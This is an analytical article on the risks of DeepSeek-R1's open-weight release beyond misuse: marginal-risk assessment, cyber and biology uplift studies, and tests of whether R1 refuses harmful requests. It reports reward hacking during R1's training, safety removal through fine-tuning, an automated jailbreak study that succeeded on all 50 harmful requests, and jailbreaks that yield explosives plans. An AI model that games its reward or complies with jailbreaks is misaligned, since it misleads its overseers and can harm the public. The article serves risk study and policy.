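# DeepSeek-R1 and the risks of open-weight release other than misuse

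## The January 2025 release and the marginal-risk method

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model released on 20 January 2025 by DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It is a reasoning model, which learned in training to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek offered R1 as a free app and as a paid service for programmers. It also published the model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. This is called an open-weight release, and the publisher cannot undo it.

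Before R1, the debate over open weights was mostly about misuse, such as whether a free model would help someone build a weapon, break into a computer or run a scam. R1 drew attention to other complaints. Critics pointed to censored answers, insecure handling of users' data, failed safety tests and the alleged copying of OpenAI's outputs, and the release added to American fears of an AI race with China. Two questions help to sort these complaints. The first is whether an assessment of misuse alone would have identified the harm. The second is whether releasing the weights contributed to it, since DeepSeek could have offered the same model only through its own service.

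### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one). The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes how it turned V3 into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

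The first result was an experimental model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a coding task with test cases. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and response $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer in the required format. Training then compared each response with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

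Training made responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The reward did not depend on how the model reached its answer. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, nonetheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer.

R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a thought. For R1 itself DeepSeek therefore began with several thousand example conversations and then ran reinforcement learning. After that came further training on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary writing, and finally a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. (The chips and the cost became material for the export-control debate.)

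R1 was "near-frontier" in January 2025 in the sense that it matched the leading model, OpenAI's o1, in maths but was well behind it in factual knowledge. On the maths benchmark AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. It trailed o1 by 71.5% to 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 30.1% to 47.0% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. The comparison is a little loose because DeepSeek took o1's figures from official reports, as OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. Blind public voting on the website Chatbot Arena gives some independent evidence that R1 was close to the frontier. On 24 January, after an adjustment for style, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model.

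DeepSeek released R1 on very permissive terms. It put the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material provided they keep the copyright notice (DeepSeek, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Release*). The licence file in DeepSeek's repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, dates from the day of the release. DeepSeek also allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs. It did not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild R1 from scratch, though they can run and modify it.

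DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. (OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's own models is a separate dispute.) DeepSeek started with existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and trained each on about 800,000 examples. More people can run these models than the full R1 because they need less memory. At one byte per parameter, the full R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes, more than any single AI chip holds in memory, whereas the smallest distilled model fits on a laptop.

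R1 is no longer near any frontier. DeepSeek (2026), *The full DeepSeek App experience, now via API*, lists an R1 update in May 2025, V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, V4 in April 2026, and V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek last updated on 17 October 2026.

### Three ways of using R1

In early 2025, people could use DeepSeek in three ways. Most used its app or website. Programmers could also connect their own products to R1 through an API, a programming interface that sends text to DeepSeek's servers and returns the model's reply. Both are forms of hosted access. The third way was to download R1's weights and run the model elsewhere.

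| Route | Who holds the data | Who runs the filters | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| App and website | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| API | DeepSeek, and the developer whose product calls it | DeepSeek on its servers; the developer can add more | DeepSeek; the developer controls only the instructions around it |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model: the user or a cloud host | Whoever runs the model, if anyone does | Anyone with a copy |

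Someone other than the user may run the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish between running an open model on one's own machine, on rented general-purpose servers, and on a dedicated model host such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. In all three cases, the original developer does not see the text the model processes by default. A hospital with its own hardware can therefore keep patient records in the building. A customer of a model host has to trust that company with its data instead of DeepSeek.

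Testing R1 through DeepSeek's official services also tests the services' filters, which are easy to overlook. Guo and colleagues describe a two-stage system. After each turn of a conversation, software compares the user's query with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards, one of which requires compliance with local laws and policies. The service then uses V3's assessment to decide whether to retract the exchange. The released weights do not include this system, and Guo and colleagues recommend that anyone who runs R1 as a service build something similar.

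It is less clear whether the app and the API had the same filter, because the paper does not distinguish between DeepSeek's official services. In November 2026 DeepSeek began to offer API customers the app's safety function, along with its search and voice functions, which suggests that API customers had lacked at least part of the safety function until then.

Hosted users also depend on decisions they have no say in. City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill* reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek stopped users of the free app from continuing conversations that had been idle for about a week. The paid API had separate rules, and one user who had built a long role-play in the app switched to the API whenever her daily quota ran out. A month earlier, an outage made DeepSeek's servers unreachable for about five hours, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek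 pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Neither event would have affected someone running a private copy of the weights.

Because downloaded copies run independently of DeepSeek, the company cannot withdraw a model it comes to regret. *DeepSeek-V3.2 Release* (DeepSeek, 2025) lists an expiry date two weeks after launch for the hosted version of a later model, V3.2-Speciale. The same page links to the model's downloadable weights, which have no expiry date. A developer also cannot stop people from altering their copies, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training of a public model could undo its safety protections.

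### Four kinds of risk

Terms for AI harms other than misuse existed before R1. In 2019, most writers on AI policy divided risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Accidents meant harm from systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed.

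Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk: harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives or beliefs of states, firms or publics. Their example is the European railway network before 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. This helped cause a war that came largely from defensive decisions. As a rough test, they ask whether a change in one person's behaviour would have removed most of the danger. If so, the problem lies with that person, but if the danger would have stayed about the same, the problem is structural. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

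Competition can also make a machine less safe. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that a jerky ride would compare badly with rivals' cars, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Commercial pressure was therefore a good part of the cause of what looked like an accident. Similarly, the worry about a rival's cheap, strong model is that it will push laboratories to skimp on testing.

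The 2019 scheme has no separate category for misalignment, which would fall under accidents. It deserves its own category because a misaligned system competently pursues something other than what its developers or users wanted, rather than blundering. R1's own training produced a mild case. DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful R1's replies were, and Guo and colleagues found that this score could keep rising while performance on programming problems fell. The model had learned to raise its score rather than give more helpful replies, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek limited it by using the helpfulness score only in the last 400 steps of the final training round.

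Non-misuse risk is the risk of harm that does not depend on the model's user intending it, and it covers accidents, misalignment and structural effects. If DeepSeek trains a model to avoid certain political subjects, DeepSeek intends the slanted answers, but the user who receives them has done nothing wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad wording could count such a developer as misusing AI, but the assessments of open models that policymakers debated in 2024 treated misuse as an outsider obtaining the model and using it to commit crimes.

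The borders between the categories are not sharp. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took its point to be that much of the danger could come from negligence, which is neither intended nor quite an accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. An app that sends personal data without proper encryption is a similar case. It counts as a non-misuse risk under the definition above, even though the AI model itself may have worked perfectly.

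### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues, 25 authors from universities, companies and civil-society groups, published their paper in February 2024, eleven months before R1. They had noticed that studies of open models often showed only that a model could do something dangerous. An open model may give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, for example, but the internet does too. The useful quantity is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow, and their method for estimating it has six steps. They apply the method to two cases, and the one about sexual images faked without the subject's consent shows the steps well.

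1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, explains how someone would carry it out, and says who that someone is and what resources they have, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. Here the culprits are individuals or online groups who make images of acquaintances and public figures.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 of them with older techniques.
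3. Describe the existing defences. These can be technical or legal. For faked images they consist mainly of removal by online platforms, which a non-profit organisation called Stop NCII helps to coordinate.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk against that background. Open image models did add something: people could adapt them to depict a particular person, and once they had shared the adapted version a novice could use it. Makers of closed models can enforce guardrails that users of open ones easily get around.
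5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Many image models run on a phone or an ordinary laptop, so there is little hope of containing them. Action against the specially adapted versions, and against the images themselves, is more practical.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption here is that people will go on misusing models already in circulation even if later ones have robust safeguards.

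The paper found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for faked images but a low one for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. The paper also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. It noted that an incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but does not establish on its own that open models increased it.

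Much of the practical work under the fourth step is measuring misuse uplift, which is how much more someone who intends harm can do with a model than without it. A typical experiment gives one group the model and another only a search engine, then compares how far each gets with the task.

The method has limits that its authors concede. It does not weigh risks against the benefits of release, count the downsides of keeping a model closed, or address dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems seize control from people. The most important limit for assessing R1 is that the definition covers only "intentional misuse".

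That restriction seems to be a choice of subject more than a requirement of the method. If an analyst replaced the attacker in the first step with a mechanism, such as an error that spreads through every product built on the same weights, the other five steps would work much as before. The analyst could ask how common such errors already were, what catches them, whether the release added any, and how hard the new ones are to stop.

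The marginal-risk method suits structural risk less well, because it measures what a single release contributed, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in structural cases no single act may contribute much. If the United States and China were already competing hard in January 2025, R1's marginal effect on the race could be close to zero even if the race remained very dangerous.

### No release, or the API only

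Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a release and some alternative, and Kapoor and colleagues leave the choice of alternative open. An assessor may compare a release with the situation before it, or with a hypothetical alternative such as a closed model behind an API. Both comparisons are worth making for R1. In the first, the alternative is that DeepSeek released nothing in any form. In the second, the API-only comparison, DeepSeek offered the same model only through its own app and API.

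Write $H_{\text{open}}$ for the amount of some harm in the world as it turned out, $H_{\text{API}}$ for the amount in the API-only world, and $H_{\text{none}}$ for the amount with no release. Then

$$H_{\text{open}} - H_{\text{none}} = (H_{\text{open}} - H_{\text{API}}) + (H_{\text{API}} - H_{\text{none}}).$$

The left side is R1's total effect. The first bracket is the part due to the open weights, and the second is the part that a closed R1 would have caused anyway. Critics of open release often cite the total effect as if it were all due to the open weights.

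The two comparisons can even give effects in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies want R1 to read their confidential contracts. In the actual world, 600 use the API and 400 run the weights on their own machines, so the contracts of 600 companies end up on DeepSeek's servers. With no release the number is zero, so R1 appears to have caused 600 exposures. Suppose also that in the API-only world, 250 of the 400 companies that run the weights themselves would have used the API and the other 150 would have stayed away. That world has 850 exposures, so compared with it, the open weights prevented 250.

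Other harms depend more on access to the weights. A person needs the weights to retrain R1 until it stops refusing dangerous requests, so little of this harm would occur if R1 were available only through an API. Under both comparisons, most of it is therefore attributable to the release. Closed access is not necessarily safe, however. Kapoor and colleagues point out that API safeguards also fail, and that some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, with similar results.

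Neither alternative world is simple to describe. Without R1, the companies in the example might have sent their contracts to another provider, in which case $H_{\text{none}}$ would not be zero. Open reasoning models would also have kept appearing, since Alibaba's Qwen team had already released a preview of a weaker one. The API-only world is easier to picture because DeepSeek had launched a preview of its reasoning model, R1-Lite, in November 2024 as a hosted service, without releasing the weights.

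The technical paper complicates estimates of the marginal risk of releasing R1's weights. DeepSeek published its training recipe along with the weights, but a company can release either without the other. If a rival laboratory learned from R1 how to train a reasoning model cheaply, it may have needed only the paper, and it would have learned nearly as much from an API-only release with the same paper.

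## What a misuse-uplift assessment finds when applied to R1

Cyberattacks make a better worked example than biological weapons because researchers tested R1's knowledge of hacking directly, whereas the public evidence about R1 and biology is mostly one remark by the head of a rival company. For both threats, the evidence does not extend to the fourth step of the method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed, in which the assessor has to show that the release increased an existing danger.

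### A novice breaks into a network

Step 1 is to name one threat and one kind of attacker. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers who discuss cyber risk often lump together different threats, such as finding software flaws and writing malware. The threat here is that a person with little technical skill or money uses R1 to get into a company's network through a known flaw that the company has not patched. This person would probably use DeepSeek's API, rent a server, or run one of the smaller distilled models.

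An assessment's findings depend on which attacker it considers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) also considers criminal gangs, which could use a model to run more scams at lower cost, and state agencies, which already employ skilled hackers and could work faster with AI. Evidence about one group does not apply to another. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, for example, two engineers from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describe malware called LameHug as a trial run for AI-driven cyber war. LameHug came from APT28, an experienced Russian hacking group, so it is poor evidence about novices.

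Step 2 is the risk that existed without R1. Unskilled attackers, whom security specialists call "script kiddies", had long relied on malicious code written by better programmers, and there was plenty of it. Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing networks, had been available for years, and criminals sold phishing kits and ransomware as services. Attackers also had fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. De Gregorio notes that by early 2025 darknet forums carried language models built for hacking and designed to run on private machines.

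For step 3, the assessor lists the defences already in place. Companies layer them so that an intruder who gets past one still faces others. They also scan their own systems for flaws, and some pay outsiders to report them. Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to close all of them. The best defence against this particular threat is to install patches promptly.

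Step 4 covers the evidence that R1 made things worse. In February 2025 MITRE published tests of how much a language model could help with a cyberattack. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reported that R1 was the first model to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly in its multiple-choice exams on offensive techniques. GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025) puts the score at 91.8% on 183 questions, and adds that the exam varies some details so that a model cannot rely on memorised answers.

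De Gregorio treats this result as a warning because a model that scores so well holds a great deal of knowledge that a malicious user could readily apply, and anyone can download it. He concedes that multiple-choice tests have limitations. Two limitations are serious for a marginal-risk assessment.

According to GBHackers, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both released in 2024, scored close behind R1. Llama 3.1 was also free to download. GBHackers is a trade news site summarising someone else's research, so its ranking deserves some caution. If the ranking is right, R1 added little to what a novice could already get from a free model, and its record score mainly shows that all the leading models contained a lot of hacking knowledge.

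The other limitation is that a model can know the answers without being able to carry out an attack. MITRE had a test much closer to the threat in step 1, in which a model acts as the intruder inside a simulated company network. GBHackers reports that Llama 3.1 70B reached its objectives there in 8 steps, compared with 130 for an agent that chose its actions at random. But the simulation results that Kouremetis and colleagues highlight are for the Llama and Mixtral families, while R1's headline result comes from the exam.

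An experiment suggests that the gap between knowledge and action was wide. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe an earlier study by their organisation, RAND, in which participants tried to solve capture-the-flag challenges by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Participants could use the best chatbots of August 2025, seven months newer than R1, but these gave them no statistically significant uplift. Even technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder challenges, though they had eight hours.

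Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer, using models current in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The agent did the work that had previously required a person to understand a model's advice and act on it.

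The 2026 result does not show what R1 could do in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that, at release, R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was little better than its predecessor, V3, at software engineering. But the 2026 result does mean that a conclusion about chatbots can go out of date within a year, and anyone who holds R1's weights can keep adapting them.

The API-only comparison from the previous section also belongs under step 4. Apart from retraining, which needs the weights, the novice could have got most of the same help through DeepSeek's servers, where the company could have monitored for abuse and closed accounts. It is unclear how much this monitoring would have achieved. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a request to find security holes in software looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or the software's owner. This makes it hard for a provider to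 tell which customers to block.

At step 5 the assessor asks how easily society could defend against whatever risk R1 added. De Gregorio is pessimistic about controls on the model itself, because limits on how many requests a user can send, watermarks in the output and monitoring all fail once the attacker runs a private copy. The full R1's size helps a little. According to NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 US government report on open weights, large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests have some effect. This constraint doesn't apply to the smaller distilled models.

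Controls on the target look more promising. Kapoor and colleagues point to Google's use of language models to explain what suspicious files do, and cite research in which such models extended the reach of a widely used fuzzing tool. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But defensive AI has its own problems, including false alarms, which could be too numerous for people to check. Sperisen and colleagues add that capture-the-flag tests measure only the attacker's gains, because nobody is defending the target.

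Step 6 is to state the assumptions. This assessment assumes that companies will use the new defensive tools, that MITRE's exam and RAND's challenges resemble real intrusions, and that R1 would have helped RAND's participants no more than the later chatbots did. Under these assumptions, R1's marginal risk for this threat was probably low in January 2025. The weak point is step 4, because none of these experiments compared novices with and without R1.

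The missing experiment would randomly assign novices to three groups, giving them a search engine alone, a search engine with Llama 3.1, or a search engine with a copy of R1 retrained never to refuse. Each group would attack the same defended network. Comparing the R1 group with the group that had only a search engine would estimate R1's misuse uplift, and comparing it with the Llama group would estimate how much R1's release added to the open models already available.

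### Biological weapons

In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcast ChinaTalk that his company had run its national-security tests on DeepSeek's models. The tests check whether a model will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". In the same answer he said he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might become so later that year or the next.

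The first half of that answer gets repeated more than the second, but both matter. "No blocks" describes whether R1 refused, not how accurate its answers were or whether they would have helped anyone more than a library. Amodei gave no figures and did not describe the method. He also runs a competitor that presents itself as the careful one, which is a reason to want the data but not to think he was wrong.

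DeepSeek's own technical paper on R1 acknowledges that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, can lead R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. The version published in *Nature* also acknowledges that open sharing "introduces potential risks of misuse", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

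*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* offers some support for the claim about reasoning. Its researchers had two AI models score how much help two other pairs of models gave in answering harmful questions. The reasoning models' answers scored higher, and in the published example the reasoning model's answer was more detailed and better organised. But a detailed plan can still be wrong, and the scoring models rated the answers without having to carry them out.

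The best evidence on whether such help matters in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups, one with internet access but AI tools blocked, and the other with both the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocol, so they had to work out the procedure and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

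The main measure was completion of three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, all participants | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

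The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. They seemed to help with cell culture, which the group using them finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated that a typical task was 1.42 times as likely to succeed with a model, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely.

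The transcripts suggest some reasons the effect was small. The models could talk someone through a routine procedure, but for the DNA task they often gave incorrect sequences and the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and those with access to the models found them less useful as the weeks went on.

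R1 was not in the trial. Hong and colleagues let participants use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked all others. They chose leading models from mid-2025 based on their scores on biology tests, and the models' safety classifiers (separate filters that screen for dangerous content) were switched off. If those models gave novices only modest help, the January 2025 version of R1 probably gave no more.

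That inference is weaker than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since better-trained users or specialised software might get more out of the same models. But they also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

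The biological assessment therefore also stops at step 4. Anthropic tested DeepSeek's model but didn't measure what people could do with it, and Hong and colleagues measured this only for other models.

### How the baseline moves

When DeepSeek released R1, the existing risk already included Llama 3.1, and a month later it included R1 too. Every open model that stays in circulation raises the baseline against which assessors measure the next one.

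The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote this into its definition in 2024. A risk counts as marginal in its analysis only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater for a powerful model with open weights than for a similar model without them.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from weaker AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
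- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

Under the second condition, the smallest of R1's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, would be part of the background. The third condition is the moving baseline. The reason for it is that nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models that haven't been released.

For a regulator deciding about one model, this makes sense. The trouble comes when many small additions follow each other. Let $p_0$ be the share of novices who can carry out some attack without any open model, and $p_k$ the share who can do so after the $k$-th open release. Then

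$$p_n - p_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (p_k - p_{k-1}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p_0$ is 5%, each new model adds 2 percentage points, and a regulator blocks any model that adds more than 3. Ten models released one after another would each correctly pass this test, but together they would raise the share who can carry out the attack to 25%.

NTIA anticipated part of this problem when it cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. But its third condition still compares each new model with what is already available. A simple remedy would be to add a fixed baseline, such as the open models available at the end of 2024, and report the change from both baselines. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows this.

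Evidence also tends to come late. NTIA pointed out that researchers mostly study models after release, so proof that a model should have stayed closed may appear only after the model is public. With R1, the *OCCULT* paper came out on 18 February 2025, 29 days after the weights were released.

The gap between open and closed models also affects the assessment. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A single figure can mislead, since R1 had caught up with o1 in maths but not in factual knowledge. Closed models then pulled ahead, and DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 brought it close to them again. Meta's Llama 4, by contrast, fell short of expectations. The 2024 estimate predates R1, so it is no guide to the present gap.

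When the lag between closed and open models is short, an attacker can already get similar help from a closed model, and open weights mainly add freedom from the provider's controls. When the lag is long, the open model's abilities have already been available under supervision for some time, and defenders have had a chance to prepare. In either case, tests of closed models give early warning about open ones. RAND's results with Claude Code are a reason to expect open agents that can do the same, and defenders have roughly the length of the lag to prepare for them.

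### Whether the method is too narrow

Critics can accept everything so far and still object that the assessment left out most of what worried people about R1. Özcan and colleagues write that risk "isn't limited to intentional misuse". They give the example of a developer who accidentally weakens an open model's safety training by fine-tuning it for an ordinary purpose. Standard tests often miss the change.

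Kapoor and colleagues deliberately left harms without a malicious user out of their account of the risks of open models, but they counted preventing one such harm among the benefits. They argue that because people can customise open models, fewer products depend on one identical system and fail together. They compare such shared failures with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a vast number of computers because so many used the same makes of processor. But if thousands of products run an unmodified copy of R1, they too could fail together, which counts against openness.

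NTIA's definition is wider because it covers the additional risks and benefits of open weights, whether or not anyone intends the harm, so it would include the accidental fine-tuning case. But its first condition excludes any harm that the closed version of a model would cause equally. For instance, it would exclude a complaint about DeepSeek's app unless the open weights made the problem larger or smaller.

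How well the six steps work outside misuse depends on the kind of harm. They can be applied to accidents if the assessor specifies a mechanism that causes the harm instead of an attacker. For example, fine-tuning R1 on a hospital's records might make it more willing to give dangerous advice. The assessor can check how often this happens with other models, including closed ones that customers can fine-tune, and whether retesting after each round of fine-tuning would catch it.

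The analysis does differ in one way for fine-tuning faults. A misuse assessment has to consider the most capable person who might try, because attackers look for the weakest target and adapt when a defence goes up. With a fine-tuning fault, no one is choosing targets, so the harm depends on how many organisations have the fault and how many people rely on their systems. A survey of ordinary users is therefore more useful than a contest between experts.

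Harm that works through other people's beliefs is much harder to fit into a misuse-uplift assessment. A rival laboratory might see R1, conclude that it is losing its lead, and spend less time on testing. That response would depend less on R1's real abilities than on what the rival thinks they are. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people were "way overreacting" to R1. In his view, the cost of a given level of quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek's model fit that trend. If he is right, some of the alarm came from a misunderstanding, which no test of the model could have measured.

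The assessor could still go through the steps. The existing risk would be what laboratories and governments believed before 20 January 2025, and step 4 would be a judgement about what they would have believed if DeepSeek had not released the weights. Amodei made such a judgement when he said that almost everything he had written about R1 and export controls would have been the same if DeepSeek had offered the model only through an API, because what mattered was that a Chinese company had built a strong model. He called the availability of the weights "mostly" a red herring. This is an informed opinion from someone with a stake in the policy, and no experiment can check it. Evidence for this kind of harm has to come from what people said and did at the time.

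An assessor can apply the six steps to the whole series of open models when harm builds up over many releases. This avoids the problem with the moving baseline, but the result is of little use to any one developer. In January 2025 DeepSeek could decide only about R1, and by the arithmetic above, holding it back might have changed the total harm very little. A finding about the series is more useful to governments and to the companies that host models, since they deal with all the models.

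The objection therefore holds against treating a misuse assessment as a complete account of R1's risks. It is weaker as a criticism of the method, because most of the method also applies to accidents. The main difficulty is assessing effects on beliefs, which would be hard for any method that compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### The case for the marginal approach

Defenders of the marginal approach have good reasons for insisting on the comparison, besides the fact that much of what a model can tell an attacker is already on the internet. NTIA worried that governments would otherwise impose stricter rules on open models than on closed systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Most organisations that commented on its report agreed with the approach. Some, including Meta and GitHub, had a commercial interest in open models or in hosting them, but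 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats, also agreed.

Starting with misuse also has an advantage, because researchers can test claims about a specific attacker with a specific goal. The results can weaken the case for alarm, as the trial by Hong and colleagues partly did. Broader worries about a release's effects on society are harder to disprove, and a regulator who acted on all of them would probably approve very little.

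Open weights also have real benefits, though Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that specific studies of their economic value are scarce. Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits besides keeping sensitive data in-house. Users of an open model can change its behaviour, whereas the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will say. Small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train. The computing time for Meta's Llama 2 models, for example, would have cost around $6 million to rent in early 2024. Outside researchers can also look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

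These benefits have limits. Without R1's training data, researchers cannot check how that data shaped the model's answers. Developers of open models also tend to see less of how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve, though DeepSeek's own app partly makes up for this. Open weights do not make the chip industry less concentrated. NTIA's comparison applies to benefits as well as risks, so R1's skill at maths would not count as a benefit of openness if an API could have provided it equally well, but the ability to run a private copy would.

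Open weights help with the misuse assessment itself. When a developer retires a closed model, scientists who depend on it often lose access and can no longer repeat their experiments. R1's January 2025 weights are still available, so researchers could run the missing trial with novices today on the exact model DeepSeek released.

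## Tests of whether R1 refuses harmful requests

Dario Amodei gave no figures when he said that DeepSeek's model had no blocks, but several other testers published theirs. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got R1 to answer every harmful request they tried, while DeepSeek rated the model about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the difference between the results comes from how each tester asked, which version of R1 they used, and whether it ran behind a filter.

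### How R1 learned to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, so developers train it further to refuse some requests. DeepSeek did part of this with a safety reward model, a second model that scores replies. According to the technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained the reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. DeepSeek trained R1 on safety prompts by rewarding replies that the reward model rated safe. The reward model evaluated the chain of thought as well as the final answer, since a model can reveal something dangerous in its reasoning before it answers.

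To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used this reward and the helpfulness score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. The first round rewarded correct answers and consistent language, so R1 earned no reward for refusing in that round.

Those 400 steps may not explain R1's weak refusals. The number of steps doesn't measure how much a model learned from them, and R1 also trained on ordinary examples from V3, which may have included refusals.

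DeepSeek trained the six distilled models without reinforcement learning, so it never applied the safety reward to them. Any tendency they have to refuse harmful requests comes from the R1-generated examples they were trained on or from the models DeepSeek fine-tuned to make them.

### Fifty requests and no refusals

The best-known test appeared on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 that covers areas such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would make the model comply, and people helped to check the results. The search found a jailbreak for all 50 requests with R1, an attack success rate of 100%. Capacity, a trade news site, reports rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5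 Sonnet.

Fifty is a small sample, but a clean sweep still says a good deal. Let $p$ be the share of all HarmBench requests on which this attack works against R1. The chance of 50 successes in 50 tries is then $p^{50}$. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves out any value of $p$ that would make such a sweep less than 2.5% likely, so its lower end is

$$p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929.$$

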